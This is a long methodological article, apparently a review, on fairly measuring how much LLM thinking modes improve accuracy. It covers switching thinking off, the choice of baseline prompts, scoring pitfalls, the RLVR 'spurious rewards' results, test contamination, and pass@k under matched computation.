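Token counts are just as necessary with thinking on. Under adaptive thinking, the default for current Claude models, a model may skip thinking on easy requests. Some Claude models also skip it when a request forces them to call a tool, which is a common way to get answers in a fixed format. If a script changes the thinking setting between a tool call and its result, the API can turn thinking off for that request without reporting an error. Even when thinking works as intended, the amount varies between models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, it ranged from 33 tokens per call for one model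 to 2,639 for another.

### What a prompt adds

ReasonLab also tested whether prompts that ask for reasoning can replace thinking. The baseline prompt asked only for the letter of the answer. On eight standard models from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families, average accuracy was 48.27% with that prompt and 52.68% with an instruction to think step by step. Four other, more elaborate prompts, such as one asking for a plan and one asking for similar worked questions, raised accuracy by 3.92 to 4.69 points over the baseline. The differences among the five reasoning prompts were not significant. Repeating the question, which makes the prompt longer without asking for reasoning, didn't help.

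On four open models with thinking on (two GPT-OSS and two Qwen3), the step-by-step instruction changed accuracy from 70.84% to 70.69%, and no prompt raised it. A prompt that had the model write a background document and then answer from it lowered accuracy by 2.95 points. Preet and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step instruction makes a model reason before it answers, which a thinking model does anyway. That is plausible, but the two groups consist of different models. A cleaner test would give the step-by-step prompt to the same hybrid model with thinking off and with thinking on.

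One of these results depended heavily on which answer the scoring program used. The prompt that asked for similar worked questions made the models write several answers in the required format, and only the last one answered the actual question. Scoring the first answer instead of the last would have cut that prompt's accuracy from 52.96% to 22.50%.

### Checking the visible answer

A reasoning-token count of zero shows that the model had no separate reasoning phase, but it doesn't show whether the model reasoned in the answer itself. Preet and colleagues checked only the token count, so Claude Sonnet 4 may have written some working before its final letter. That would be one explanation for its small gain from thinking.

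A comparison should also measure the length of the visible answer, because even models sold as non-thinking can write a great deal. Marie (2026), in *Disable "Thinking," Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, found that several recent Instruct models produce thousands of tokens on AIME problems, including false starts and questions to themselves. One of them, Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the first version of Qwen3 with thinking off. A study that used the newer model as its baseline would find a much smaller benefit from thinking, partly because that model also reasons at length. Wang and colleagues' hybrid had the same problem, writing almost 3,000 tokens per answer with thinking off.

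An answer's length is not a reliable sign of how much reasoning it contains. In one of Lei and colleagues' examples, Gemini 3 Flash answered a yes/no question about Eve only after writing 137 words about the survival of the human species, hardly any of which bore on the question. But a single short equation can contain all the reasoning a problem needs. The last check is therefore to read the answers, or have another model read them, and look for reasoning steps.

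Lei and colleagues turned this into three measures of the text before the final answer:

- The empty-thinking rate is the percentage of replies that contain only the final answer, in a readable format.
- Question–pre-answer relevance measures how closely the text relates to the question. A separate model converts each into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. An empty text scores 0.
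- The explicit inference rate is the percentage of replies in which the text contains at least one step of reasoning towards the answer, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 judges this from the question and the text, without knowing which model wrote it or whether the answer was right. Restating the question or asserting a relevant fact doesn't count.

The explicit inference rate matters most for a baseline, and it seems reliable. Five people labelled a sample of 600 replies and agreed with GPT-5.5's labels on 98.8% of them on average. The rates were similar when Claude Opus 4.8 judged all the replies instead.

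Lei and colleagues applied the measures to six models under six settings:

| Setting | Thinking | Addition to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Think-on | On | None |
| Think-off | Off | None |
| Step-by-step | Off | An instruction to think step by step |
| Soft | Off | Permission for a very short lead-in, but no explanation |
| Strict | Off | An instruction to give the final answer without any reasoning |
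| Prefix | Off | The first words of the reply, "The answer is", and an open answer box for the model to fill |

The models were three Qwen3 hybrids, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which was set to its minimal thinking level. They answered two sets of yes/no questions, two of multiple-choice questions and two of open-ended mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH.

With thinking off and no further instruction, 5% of replies to yes/no questions contained explicit reasoning, compared with 46% for multiple choice and 99.7% for open-ended mathematics (99.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash). In a typical case, Qwen3-4B solved an equation in its ordinary answer by rewriting 4 as 2², setting the exponents equal and finding *x* = 4.

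How often a model reasons explicitly with thinking switched off depends partly on the format of the question. When Lei and colleagues rewrote numerical multiple-choice questions so that Qwen3-32B only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, the explicit inference rate fell from 87% to 37%. When they instead removed the options and asked for the number, it rose to 90%. An off setting that passes the check on a yes/no test may therefore fail it on a mathematics test, so researchers need to repeat the check on the test they are using.

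### What answer-only replies cost

Telling a model not to reason only partly works. The strict instruction lowered the explicit inference rate on open-ended mathematics from 99.7% to 62%. With Gemini excluded, the share of replies containing only an answer rose from almost none to about 40%, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points.

That average combines models that followed the instruction with models that didn't. The table shows the change in accuracy from think-off to strict, in points, and the percentage of strict replies that contained only an answer.

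| Model | GSM8K, change | GSM8K, answer only | MATH, change | MATH, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.1 | 0.0% | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.9 | 0.5% | −1.8 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | −49.0 | 93.2% | −6.2 | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −25.1 | 86.8% | −16.9 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | −22.7 | 100% | −28.5 | 99.8% |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B kept reasoning despite the instruction not to, and their scores barely fell. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction nearly every time, and its scores fell by 23 and 29 points. Omitting the written steps therefore lowers scores by closer to 25 points than to 15, at least for GPT-5.4 on these two tests.

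The prefix setting is harder for a model to ignore, because the model has to start with an answer. On the four models that allowed it (the Qwen3 hybrids and DeepSeek), accuracy on open-ended mathematics fell from 84% to 33%, counting only the first answer each model gave. Unreadable answers, almost all of them from DeepSeek, account for at most 6 of those 51 points. The prefix was not the only difference between the runs, since the prefix runs used a different version of DeepSeek and fewer questions for two of the Qwen models. The method is unavailable for recent Claude models, because Anthropic's API no longer accepts replies that the user has begun.

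With thinking disabled, Claude Opus 5 sometimes leaks internal thinking tags into its visible text, which may cause a scoring program to parse the answer incorrectly. Anthropic warns that telling the model not to think makes these leaks more common.

Lei and colleagues' think-on scores are an unreliable measure of how much thinking helps on MATH. Qwen3-4B scored 55.3% with thinking on and 69.1% with it off, and Qwen3-32B scored 59.1% and 72.3%. With thinking on, the models had only 4,096 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, and MATH problems often need more. The think-on scores were probably lower because many replies ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

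### Should the baseline explain its steps?

A researcher has to decide whether the off side may show its working. Qwen3-32B's results on GSM8K, where the answers are short enough for the token limit to matter less, show how much depends on this. The model scored 93.1% with thinking on, 93.4% with thinking off, and 44.4% with thinking off and the strict instruction. The total gap divides in the same way as the gaps between models did earlier:

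$$93.1 - 44.4 = (93.1 - 93.4) + (93.4 - 44.4) = -0.3 + 49.0$$

Thinking appears to add 49 points over a baseline that isn't allowed to explain its steps, but nothing over one that is. Qwen3-32B therefore needs to write out its working to solve these problems, but it can do so just as well in the answer as in a separate trace.

A baseline that is allowed to explain its steps suits the claim that a separate thinking phase improves on the answers a model would otherwise give. It also suits product claims, because customers rarely tell a standard model not to show its working. For claims about reasoning training, the standard model in the pair should normally be allowed to explain its steps too, because it has no separate thinking phase and a ban would put only that model at a disadvantage.

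An answer-only baseline suits the claim that written reasoning of any kind improves answers. Both sides should get the same answer-only instruction, so that only the thinking side has a trace and the visible answers are alike. The researcher then has to report how many replies followed the instruction. If only 40% did, the baseline mixes replies with and without written reasoning, and its score mostly reflects which models complied. Part of the drop in accuracy may also come from the unfamiliar answer format. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since Cobbe and colleagues' model did far worse without written solutions even when they had trained it to give only the answer.

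ReasonLab's 12.74-point gain for GPT-5.4 was measured with a prompt that asked only for a letter, so it estimates what thinking adds to an answer given without written reasoning. A step-by-step prompt raised the eight standard models' scores by about 4 points. Thinking may therefore add less to GPT-5.4's score when the comparison is with its own step-by-step answers, but Preet and colleagues didn't run GPT-5.4 with that prompt.

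If the budget allows, it is better to run both baselines, one where the model answers directly and one where it shows its working. This matters less on yes/no questions, because most models already answer those directly with thinking off. The prompt for the baseline with working should ask for a worked solution rather than the model's internal reasoning. Some Claude models, including Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, may refuse to reproduce that reasoning in the answer, and refusals would make the baseline look worse than it is.

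### When there is no off setting

When a model's thinking can't be switched off, the cleanest option is to exclude the model from the on/off comparison, as Preet and colleagues did with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a growing limitation, because the excluded models now include Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the remaining models tend to be smaller or older. A finding about them may not hold for the models that people care about most.

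Comparing effort levels keeps these models in the study, but it only measures the effect of additional thinking. Thinking may still matter a lot even if the scores at low and high effort are the same. GPT-5.4 gained 12.17 points between no reasoning and the low setting but only 0.57 between low and medium, so a study that could test only low and medium would have missed about 95% of the gain.

According to Anthropic, the effort setting controls how much work Claude puts into the whole response, including the visible answer. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, says the model almost always thinks at high effort but may skip thinking on simpler problems at lower levels. Those skipped problems make a poor non-thinking baseline because they are easier, so accuracy on them could be higher than on the rest even if thinking helps every time. The comparison has to include all questions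 at both effort levels and report the reasoning tokens actually used.

Researchers can also use a different model as a stand-in. An open model such as a Qwen3 hybrid gives them full control, including over the first words of the reply. A close relative from the same developer may be a better match. For example, Claude Opus 5, which can run without thinking, could stand in for Opus 5.5, which can't. Either way, the size of an effect may not carry over from one model to another. In ReasonLab, the same change of setting had six times the effect on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Sonnet 4. A stand-in is therefore more useful for showing that an effect can occur than for estimating its size.

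If none of these is good enough, the claim must be weaker. A study of GPT-6 Astra can still support a claim about the product by reporting accuracy and cost at each effort level, but it can't show how much of any lead over a standard model comes from thinking.

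## Giving the standard model a fair test

Even when researchers choose a suitable counterpart and properly switch off thinking, their testing methods can make the standard model score too low, which overstates the benefit of thinking. Five mistakes are common, and each leaves signs in the results.

| Mistake | How it looks in the results | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt format missing from the model's training | The score jumps when the wording changes in ways that shouldn't matter | Try several prompts |
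| No worked examples | The answer is missing, in the wrong format, or followed by unrelated text | Add a few examples |
| A strict answer parser | The scoring program rejects correct answers | Score the same answers with a second program and read a sample of the rejected ones |
| The wrong temperature | Answers get stuck repeating themselves (too low) or lose the thread (too high) | Use the developer's recommended setting |
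| A shorter output limit | Many answers stop at the same length without a conclusion | Count the answers that reach the limit |

The grading program alone can create a gap between two models' scores. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave each model 20 attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. On MATH-500, a standard grading program put the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B 10.8 points behind its own base model (78.0% vs. 88.8%). With another program, Math-Verify, the gap was 0.8 points (84.4% vs. 85.2%). ReasonLab's scores were similarly sensitive to which answer the program extracted.

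Worked examples made an even larger difference. The instruction-tuned Llama3-70B solved about 58% of GSM8K without examples and 91.5% with eight. Many of its answers without examples were probably right but in a form that the scoring program missed, and the examples taught it the expected form. It seems unlikely that a model of this size would fail 42% of school word problems in all 20 attempts. Munjal and colleagues suggest instead that instruction tuning makes models more dependent on examples. But examples lowered the Qwen3-8B base model's score on the same test from 97.7% to 93.0%.

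### Seven papers with low starting scores

These mistakes may have affected several well-known papers on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers. One trained a model on a single example, three rewarded a model for its own confidence, and another, *Spurious Rewards*, used rewards unrelated to correctness.

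Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's score for its model before training with the score that Alibaba's Qwen team or a standardised evaluation had published for the same model. In most of the papers, the starting score was far too low. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when properly tested. They concluded that better prompts, parsing and sampling settings could have produced the same improvements without changing any weights.

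Their comparison wasn't entirely even, because the Qwen team's scores came from prompts with worked examples and some of the papers' scores didn't. Chandak and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that a method claiming to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than adding a few examples to the prompt does.

A different starting score can greatly change the gain credited to training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with several different rewards. They reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500. A short review by Graphcore Research, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, compares this with the 64.3% from the standardised evaluation. The table shows the gain from each reward, in percentage points, measured from each starting score.

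| What earned a reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5 | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 76.5 | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 75.4 | +26.0 | +11.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5 | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Chance (a 50% probability for every response) | 70.8 | +21.4 | +6.5 |
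| Any answer in a box | 63.2 | +13.8 | −1.1 |

With the higher starting score, the gain from random rewards shrinks by more than two-thirds and the gain from rewarding boxed answers disappears. The ranking of the rewards stays the same.

A reader of Chandak and colleagues' post objected that the last column mixes two test setups. The trained models' scores came from Shao and colleagues' setup, while the 64.3% came from another. If the better setup also added 15 points to the trained models' scores, the gains would be as large as Shao and colleagues reported. The reader noted that Qwen's own report lists a score of only 55.4% for the model, so 49% seemed believable.

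Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4%, which appears in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), is for the full MATH collection rather than MATH-500. They added that papers on two other training methods, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, reported 64.8% and 63.6% on MATH-500. They agreed that retesting every model under one setup would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained weights hadn't been released. They said their main point was that if different test settings can raise accuracy this much, it is unclear whether the training improved reasoning.

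The objection is right about the size of the gain. If the randomly rewarded model still scores 70.8% under the better setup, its gain is 6.5 points. If the setup helps that model as much as it helped the untrained one, the gain is 21.4 points. The true gain is probably closer to 6.5, because a model that has already learned to answer in the right form has less to gain from a better prompt. Settling this requires testing both the untrained and the trained model under both setups, because subtracting scores from different papers can't do it.

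Shao and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that a large part of the gain needed no training. When they made the untrained model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python", it scored 64.4%. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they wrapped each question in meaningless placeholder text, which raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, to about 69%. This beat Qwen's default prompt and two prompts from other research groups. Training with random rewards brought the model only about 2 points higher than the placeholder text did. The 19-point gain is a clear sign that the original score of 49.4% depended on the prompt as well as the model.

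### Three confounds in claims about training

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that researchers often mistake three other things for real improvement from RLVR. They consider reported gains in reasoning provisional until researchers have ruled these out, though they don't claim that the training is ineffective.

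The first confound is an unequal budget, such as giving the trained model many attempts per question and the base model one. The second is that training can make a model attempt questions it used to decline. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B left only 76, but their accuracy on the questions both attempted was almost identical (17.4% and 17.5%). The distilled model could therefore get more answers right in total without being any more accurate on those questions. Attempting more questions doesn't always explain the whole gain, since DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 7 points on the questions both attempted. The third confound is contamination, where the model has seen the test questions, or something close to them, during training.

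Tu and colleagues also retested seven RLVR-trained models on AIME 2024 under a single setup. Six scored lower than their developers had reported, and the average drop across all seven was about 5 points. Open-RS3-1.5B fell the most, from 46.7% to 30.9%. Standardising a test can therefore lower a trained model's score as well as raise an untrained one's. However, some of the developers had used different scoring methods, and the retest did not include the models before RLVR training, so it does not show that any particular gain shrank.

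At a minimum, Tu and colleagues ask researchers to give both models the same number of attempts, plot accuracy against that number, and repeat the evaluation with at least three random seeds. They also ask for the number of unanswered questions, accuracy on questions both models attempted, and at least one test with no sign of contamination.

### Why random rewards helped Qwen

Shao and colleagues used GRPO, the training method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, which scores each output relative to others for the same question. If the rewards are random, right and wrong outputs both have an expected advantage of zero, so on average the rewards shouldn't push the model in any direction.

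Shao and colleagues' explanation is a safety limit in GRPO called clipping, which stops the model from changing too much in one round. For each token, the method tracks the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

between the token's current probability and its probability at the start of the round. Once $\rho$ rises above 1.2, rewards can no longer push it higher, but penalties can still push it down. Below 0.8, the reverse applies. With random rewards, the pushes cancel out inside this range, and outside it they pull the probability back.

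The limit restricts increases in the probability of rare tokens more than common ones. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never restricts it. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Over many rounds, the model does more of what it already tended to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, although individual runs sometimes improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same tendency in a much simpler problem with two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option that the model already preferred, while an older method, REINFORCE, did not.

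Whether this helps depends on the habit it strengthens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has an unusual and useful habit of writing Python code and then predicting its output, without any way to run it. It does this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, correctly predicted the output as 10.816653826391969, and gave the exact answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. After training with random rewards, about 95% of its answers contained code.

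Llama models and OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, either lack this habit of writing code or do it badly. OLMo2-7B wrote no code. Its instruction-tuned version wrote code in 98% of its answers, but those answers were right 21% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without code. Making Llama3.1-8B-Instruct start with the sentence about Python lowered its score by 21.6 points, whereas the same change raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0. This explains why rewards unrelated to correctness nearly always failed outside the Qwen family, while rewarding correct answers still helped OLMo.

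Code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any answer containing code, rewarding boxed answers no longer raised MATH-500 scores, but rewarding wrong answers still raised them as much as before. They suggest that training also reduced repetition. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), another of the seven papers, found repetition in as many as 20% of the same model's answers before training, compared with about 2% for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct.

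The low starting score weakens *Spurious Rewards* less than it would weaken a paper that proposes a new training method. Shao and colleagues argued that training can bring out existing abilities and that large gains on Qwen models are weak evidence of new ones. A prompt that produces most of the same gain supports that argument. But it undermines the claim in their abstract that random rewards "nearly" match correct ones, because correct rewards gain more than twice as much as random ones when measured from 64.3%.

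### Contaminated tests

Qwen models may also do well on MATH-500 because they have memorised some of it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B was given only the first 40% of a problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word and solved it, while Llama3.1-8B generated a different ending and got the answer wrong.

Tu and colleagues tested this more widely by showing models the first 80% of each problem and asking them to complete and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58.0% of MATH-500 problems correctly, and a Llama model 2.8%. On AIME 2025, which is newer, both scored zero. The gap between the models on MATH-500 is striking, but Qwen's drop on AIME is weaker evidence of memorisation, because AIME problems are much harder and a model that had memorised nothing would also do worse on them.

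Comparing two years of AIME largely avoids this problem, because the exams are meant to be similarly difficult. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues' random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended, correct rewards kept a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Most of the benefit of uninformative rewards therefore disappeared on unfamiliar questions, as memorisation would predict. Each exam set has only 30 problems, so the difference between the two years is a rough estimate.

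*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that uninformative rewards activate memorised shortcuts inside Qwen models. It counts a question as leaked if a model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the paper needs to prove, because a model can also start answering correctly when it learns the answer format or stops repeating itself.

These surprising results may not require memorisation. In *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues tested several of them across different models and subjects. Besides inaccurate rewards, they examined claims that one training example is enough and that a model can learn from its failures alone. Many of the results appeared only when the model already had a high pass@k on the task before training. On harder tasks, the models learned little from these techniques, but ordinary training with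 accurate rewards still worked.

Pass@k is worth measuring before training, because if the untrained model often finds the right answer within a few attempts, a better prompt might bring out much of the same ability as training. A high pass@k can come from memorisation or real skill, so it doesn't show which explains Qwen's results.

If the thinking and standard models come from different families, one may have an unfair advantage because its training data included the test questions and the other's didn't. Using the same weights for both avoids this problem, but memorisation can still hide the value of thinking if the model recalls answers without it. The safest choice is a test published after both models' training data ended.

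### When the baseline is a base model

A fair test is hardest to arrange for a base model, because it only continues text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers shouldn't treat a base model's outputs as attempts to answer correctly. A good textbook, for example, sometimes follows a question with a common wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake. A base model that imitates such a passage is doing what it learned to do, but a scoring program marks it wrong. Instruction tuning changes this by training the model on requests followed by successful responses.

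Chan and colleagues conclude that we can't assume findings about base models' reasoning hold for instruction-tuned models. This is a good reason not to use a base model as a stand-in for standard models in general. But a claim about what RLVR did to a particular base model requires that base model's score, even if it is awkward to measure.

Base models can also do well under suitable conditions. In Munjal and colleagues' study, they beat their instruction-tuned versions in six of eight pairs on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, without worked examples. The comparison was uneven because the base models explored 20 different first tokens, while the tuned models used ordinary sampling to produce 20 answers. Two of the base models also have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which looks like a copying error. Still, the result suggests that doing badly with a single prompt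 isn't enough to show that a base model is weak.

Researchers can make a base model a fairer baseline by showing it worked examples, as Boizard and colleagues did. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* put its single training problem in the prompt as an example, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B performed well. The paper also used a language model to check for correct answers outside the expected box. The results were very similar to those from the parser, so strict parsing doesn't explain that paper's gains.

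Another option is to train a second copy of the base model with rewards for format alone. Both copies learn how to present an answer, and both are tested with the same prompt and scoring. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points and rewarding boxed answers raised it by 13.8, so accurate rewards added about 15 points more than format training. This estimate doesn't depend on whether the untrained model's score should be 49% or 64%. Shao and colleagues recommend using both format and random rewards as baselines.

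### Cheap improvements

It makes sense to try simple ways of improving the standard model before crediting a gain to thinking. The obvious one is a step-by-step prompt, which added about 4 points in ReasonLab, if the baseline is allowed to show its working. Another option, for a baseline that has to answer directly, is to send the prompt twice.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) explains why repeating the prompt might help. Most language models can use only earlier tokens when processing a token. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without access to the question. When the prompt is repeated, every token in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy.

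One study tested seven models without reasoning, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly reduced it in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the extra length wasn't responsible. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 cases and hurt in 1. If a study repeats the prompt for both the standard and the thinking model, most of the benefit will therefore probably go to the standard model.

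The 47 wins overstate how often repetition would help on an ordinary test. Half of the 70 combinations were particularly favourable to repetition, because 21 put the options before the question and 14 used two tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the benefit. On one of those tasks, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. But even if all 35 favourable combinations were wins, at least 12 of the other 35 were also wins and none were losses, which is more than chance would explain.

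Repeating the question didn't help in ReasonLab. An earlier study of reading comprehension, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), also found no gain, but it repeated only the question, not the passage. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* raises similar doubts about a wider range of prompting techniques, including asking a model to reread the question. By contrast, *Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter*, a post by the software company Orq.ai, reports that the benefit holds across 13 newer models.

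These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different models and repeated different parts of the prompt. Repetition probably helps most when the order of the prompt makes a question hard to process, and may do little otherwise. It only makes the input longer, so a researcher can easily try it on the actual test.

If researchers try twenty prompts on the standard model and report the best score, that score will be high partly by luck. They should choose the prompt on a separate set of questions and try the same number of prompts on the thinking model. Otherwise, in fixing a baseline that was too low, they may set it too high.

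## Giving both sides the same amount of computation

A thinking model that writes ten times as much text as its non-thinking counterpart does more computation, because a language model runs once for every token it writes. It may also use that computation better, for example by checking its steps or abandoning a wrong approach. To separate these two possible advantages, researchers can let the counterpart use the same amount of computation in a simpler way, such as writing several answers and taking the most common one. If both sides share the same weights, any lead the thinking model keeps must come from how it uses the computation.

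"The same amount" can mean several things, and the choice often decides which side wins.

| Held equal | What the researcher does | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Caps every answer at the same number of tokens | A tight limit favours short answers. A loose one favours thinking, because the other side stops early and leaves most of it unused |
| Tokens used | Lets the counterpart write several answers until the totals match | Depends on how one answer is chosen from the several |
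| Number of answers | Takes one answer, or *k* answers, from each side | Thinking, because each of its answers is longer |
| Money | Spends the same sum on each side | The model with the cheaper tokens, until prices change |
| Time | Allows the same wait | Many short answers written in parallel |

Token counts are a good measure of computation when both sides use the same weights, but only a rough one when the models differ, since a larger model uses more computation per token.

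### An equal output limit

In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems with thinking on and off, under the same limit on total output. With thinking on, the trace and the answer share that limit, so a long trace can use it up before the answer begins.

| Limit | Accuracy, thinking off | Tokens used | Accuracy, thinking on | Tokens used | Traces that finished |
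|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 87.5% | 146 | 18.0% | 255 | 1.4% |
| 512 | 93.1% | 152 | 56.9% | 460 | 37.4% |

Thinking seems to cost 36 points at the 512-token limit. To find out why, Nie and colleagues split the thinking score into replies that finished and replies that the limit cut off. If $F$ is the share that finished, $\alpha_c$ their accuracy and $\alpha_t$ the accuracy of the rest, then

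$$\text{Acc} = F\,\alpha_c + (1 - F)\,\alpha_t = 0.374 \times 99.0\% + 0.626 \times 31.8\% = 56.9\%$$

The finished replies were almost always right, so the low score comes from the 63% that the limit cut off. (The 99.0% doesn't show that thinking beats the 93.1% without it, because the traces that finish early tend to belong to the easier problems.) The same formula gives a rough idea of when thinking would catch up. If the two accuracies stayed the same, the share of finished traces would have to reach

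$$F = \frac{93.1 - 31.8}{99.0 - 31.8} = 0.91$$

In the experiment, thinking mode caught up with non-thinking mode at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 tokens per problem compared with 153 for non-thinking mode.

Comparisons at either limit can mislead. At 512 tokens, the comparison mostly measures how many traces fit. That is useful to a developer whose product has such a limit, but it doesn't measure whether a complete trace improves the answer. At 2,048 tokens, most traces fit, but thinking gets almost five times as much computation, so a lead could come from the extra computation alone. On GSM8K, thinking had no lead at that limit despite the extra computation.

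A tight limit also lowers accuracy most on hard questions, because their traces are longer. On MATH-500 with 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B with thinking on solved 81.4% of the easiest problems and 21.6% of the hardest. *AdaptThink* (2025) found on the same test that thinking helps notably only on hard problems, so the limit removes most of the cases where thinking could have helped.

Some of Nie and colleagues' other claims are weaker, including their inference that a fallback in their scoring program favours thinking. When the program found no marked answer, it took the last number in the text. They report that thinking at 512 tokens would score below 6% without this fallback. But the finished replies alone should give 37%, so the stricter scoring must have rejected finished answers too. It would probably also have lowered the score without thinking, since only 0.6% of those answers at 256 tokens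 contained a marked result.

They also tried reserving half of the 512 tokens for the answer, but the accuracy, average length and share of replies that hit the limit were all identical to those of the ordinary run, which suggests that the reservation never took effect. In a more informative test, the model thought for 256 tokens, and then the same model with thinking off read the unfinished trace and answered. Its accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 87.0% when it had no trace to read.

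The longer traces of the newer Qwen3.5 models explain their larger losses better than model size does, although Nie and colleagues conclude that the loss grows with size. At 512 tokens, the 8B Qwen3 model lost 36 points and a 27B Qwen3.5 model lost 77. But a 9B Qwen3.5 model lost 78 points, and Qwen3-32B lost only 38 on a sample of 120 problems.

### One long answer or ten short ones

Researchers can give the standard model more computation instead of capping the thinking model's. Suppose a thinking model writes one answer of 10,000 tokens to a question and is right 60% of the time. A standard model writes ten answers of 1,000 tokens, each with a 30% chance of being right. Both models write 10,000 tokens, but the standard model's result depends on how researchers get one final answer from its ten.

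| Rule for the ten answers | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Count a success if any answer is right (pass@10) | 97% |
| A perfect verifier picks the answer | 97% |
| Majority vote, when the wrong answers are all different | 86% |
| Majority vote, when the wrong answers are all the same | 10% |
| Pick one at random | 30% |

The first figure is $1 - 0.7^{10}$. A *verifier* is a program or model that judges answers, and a perfect one finds a right answer whenever the samples contain one. Unit tests for code and proof checkers are close to perfect. Most questions have no such verifier, and for them pass@10 is only an upper bound on the accuracy a user could get. A majority vote needs no verifier, but it picks the right answer only if that answer is more common than any single wrong one. Depending on the rule for choosing among the samples, the standard model easily beats the thinking model's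 60% or falls far below it.

Researchers have to estimate pass@*k* from a sample of answers. The usual estimator, which *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives in a study of a different kind of language model, takes *n* answers per question, of which *c* are right, and averages the following over all questions:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn from the *n* are all wrong. With 3 right answers out of 10 and *k* = 5, it is 21/252, so pass@5 is 91.7%. Putting the observed 30% into $1 - (1-p)^5$ would give 83.2%, and this method underestimates pass@5 on average. The estimate varies least when *n* is much larger than *k*. When they are equal, each question scores either 1 or 0.

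### When guessing looks like ability

Pass@*k* overstates the ability of a model that guesses widely when there are few possible answers. A random guess on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right, but ten such guesses have a 94% chance of including the right answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect with a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave at least one correct answer to every problem. Random guessing among 30 values would have a 97% chance of finding the right one within 100 attempts.

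They propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of questions on which at least a proportion τ of the attempts are right. Consider a model that gets every question right half the time, and another that always gets half the questions right and never the other half. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At ten attempts the first model scores 99.9% and the second still 50%, but if a question counts only when 80% of attempts are right, the first scores 0 and the second 50%. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@*k* is a weighted average of Cover@τ, written $G(\tau)$:

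$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

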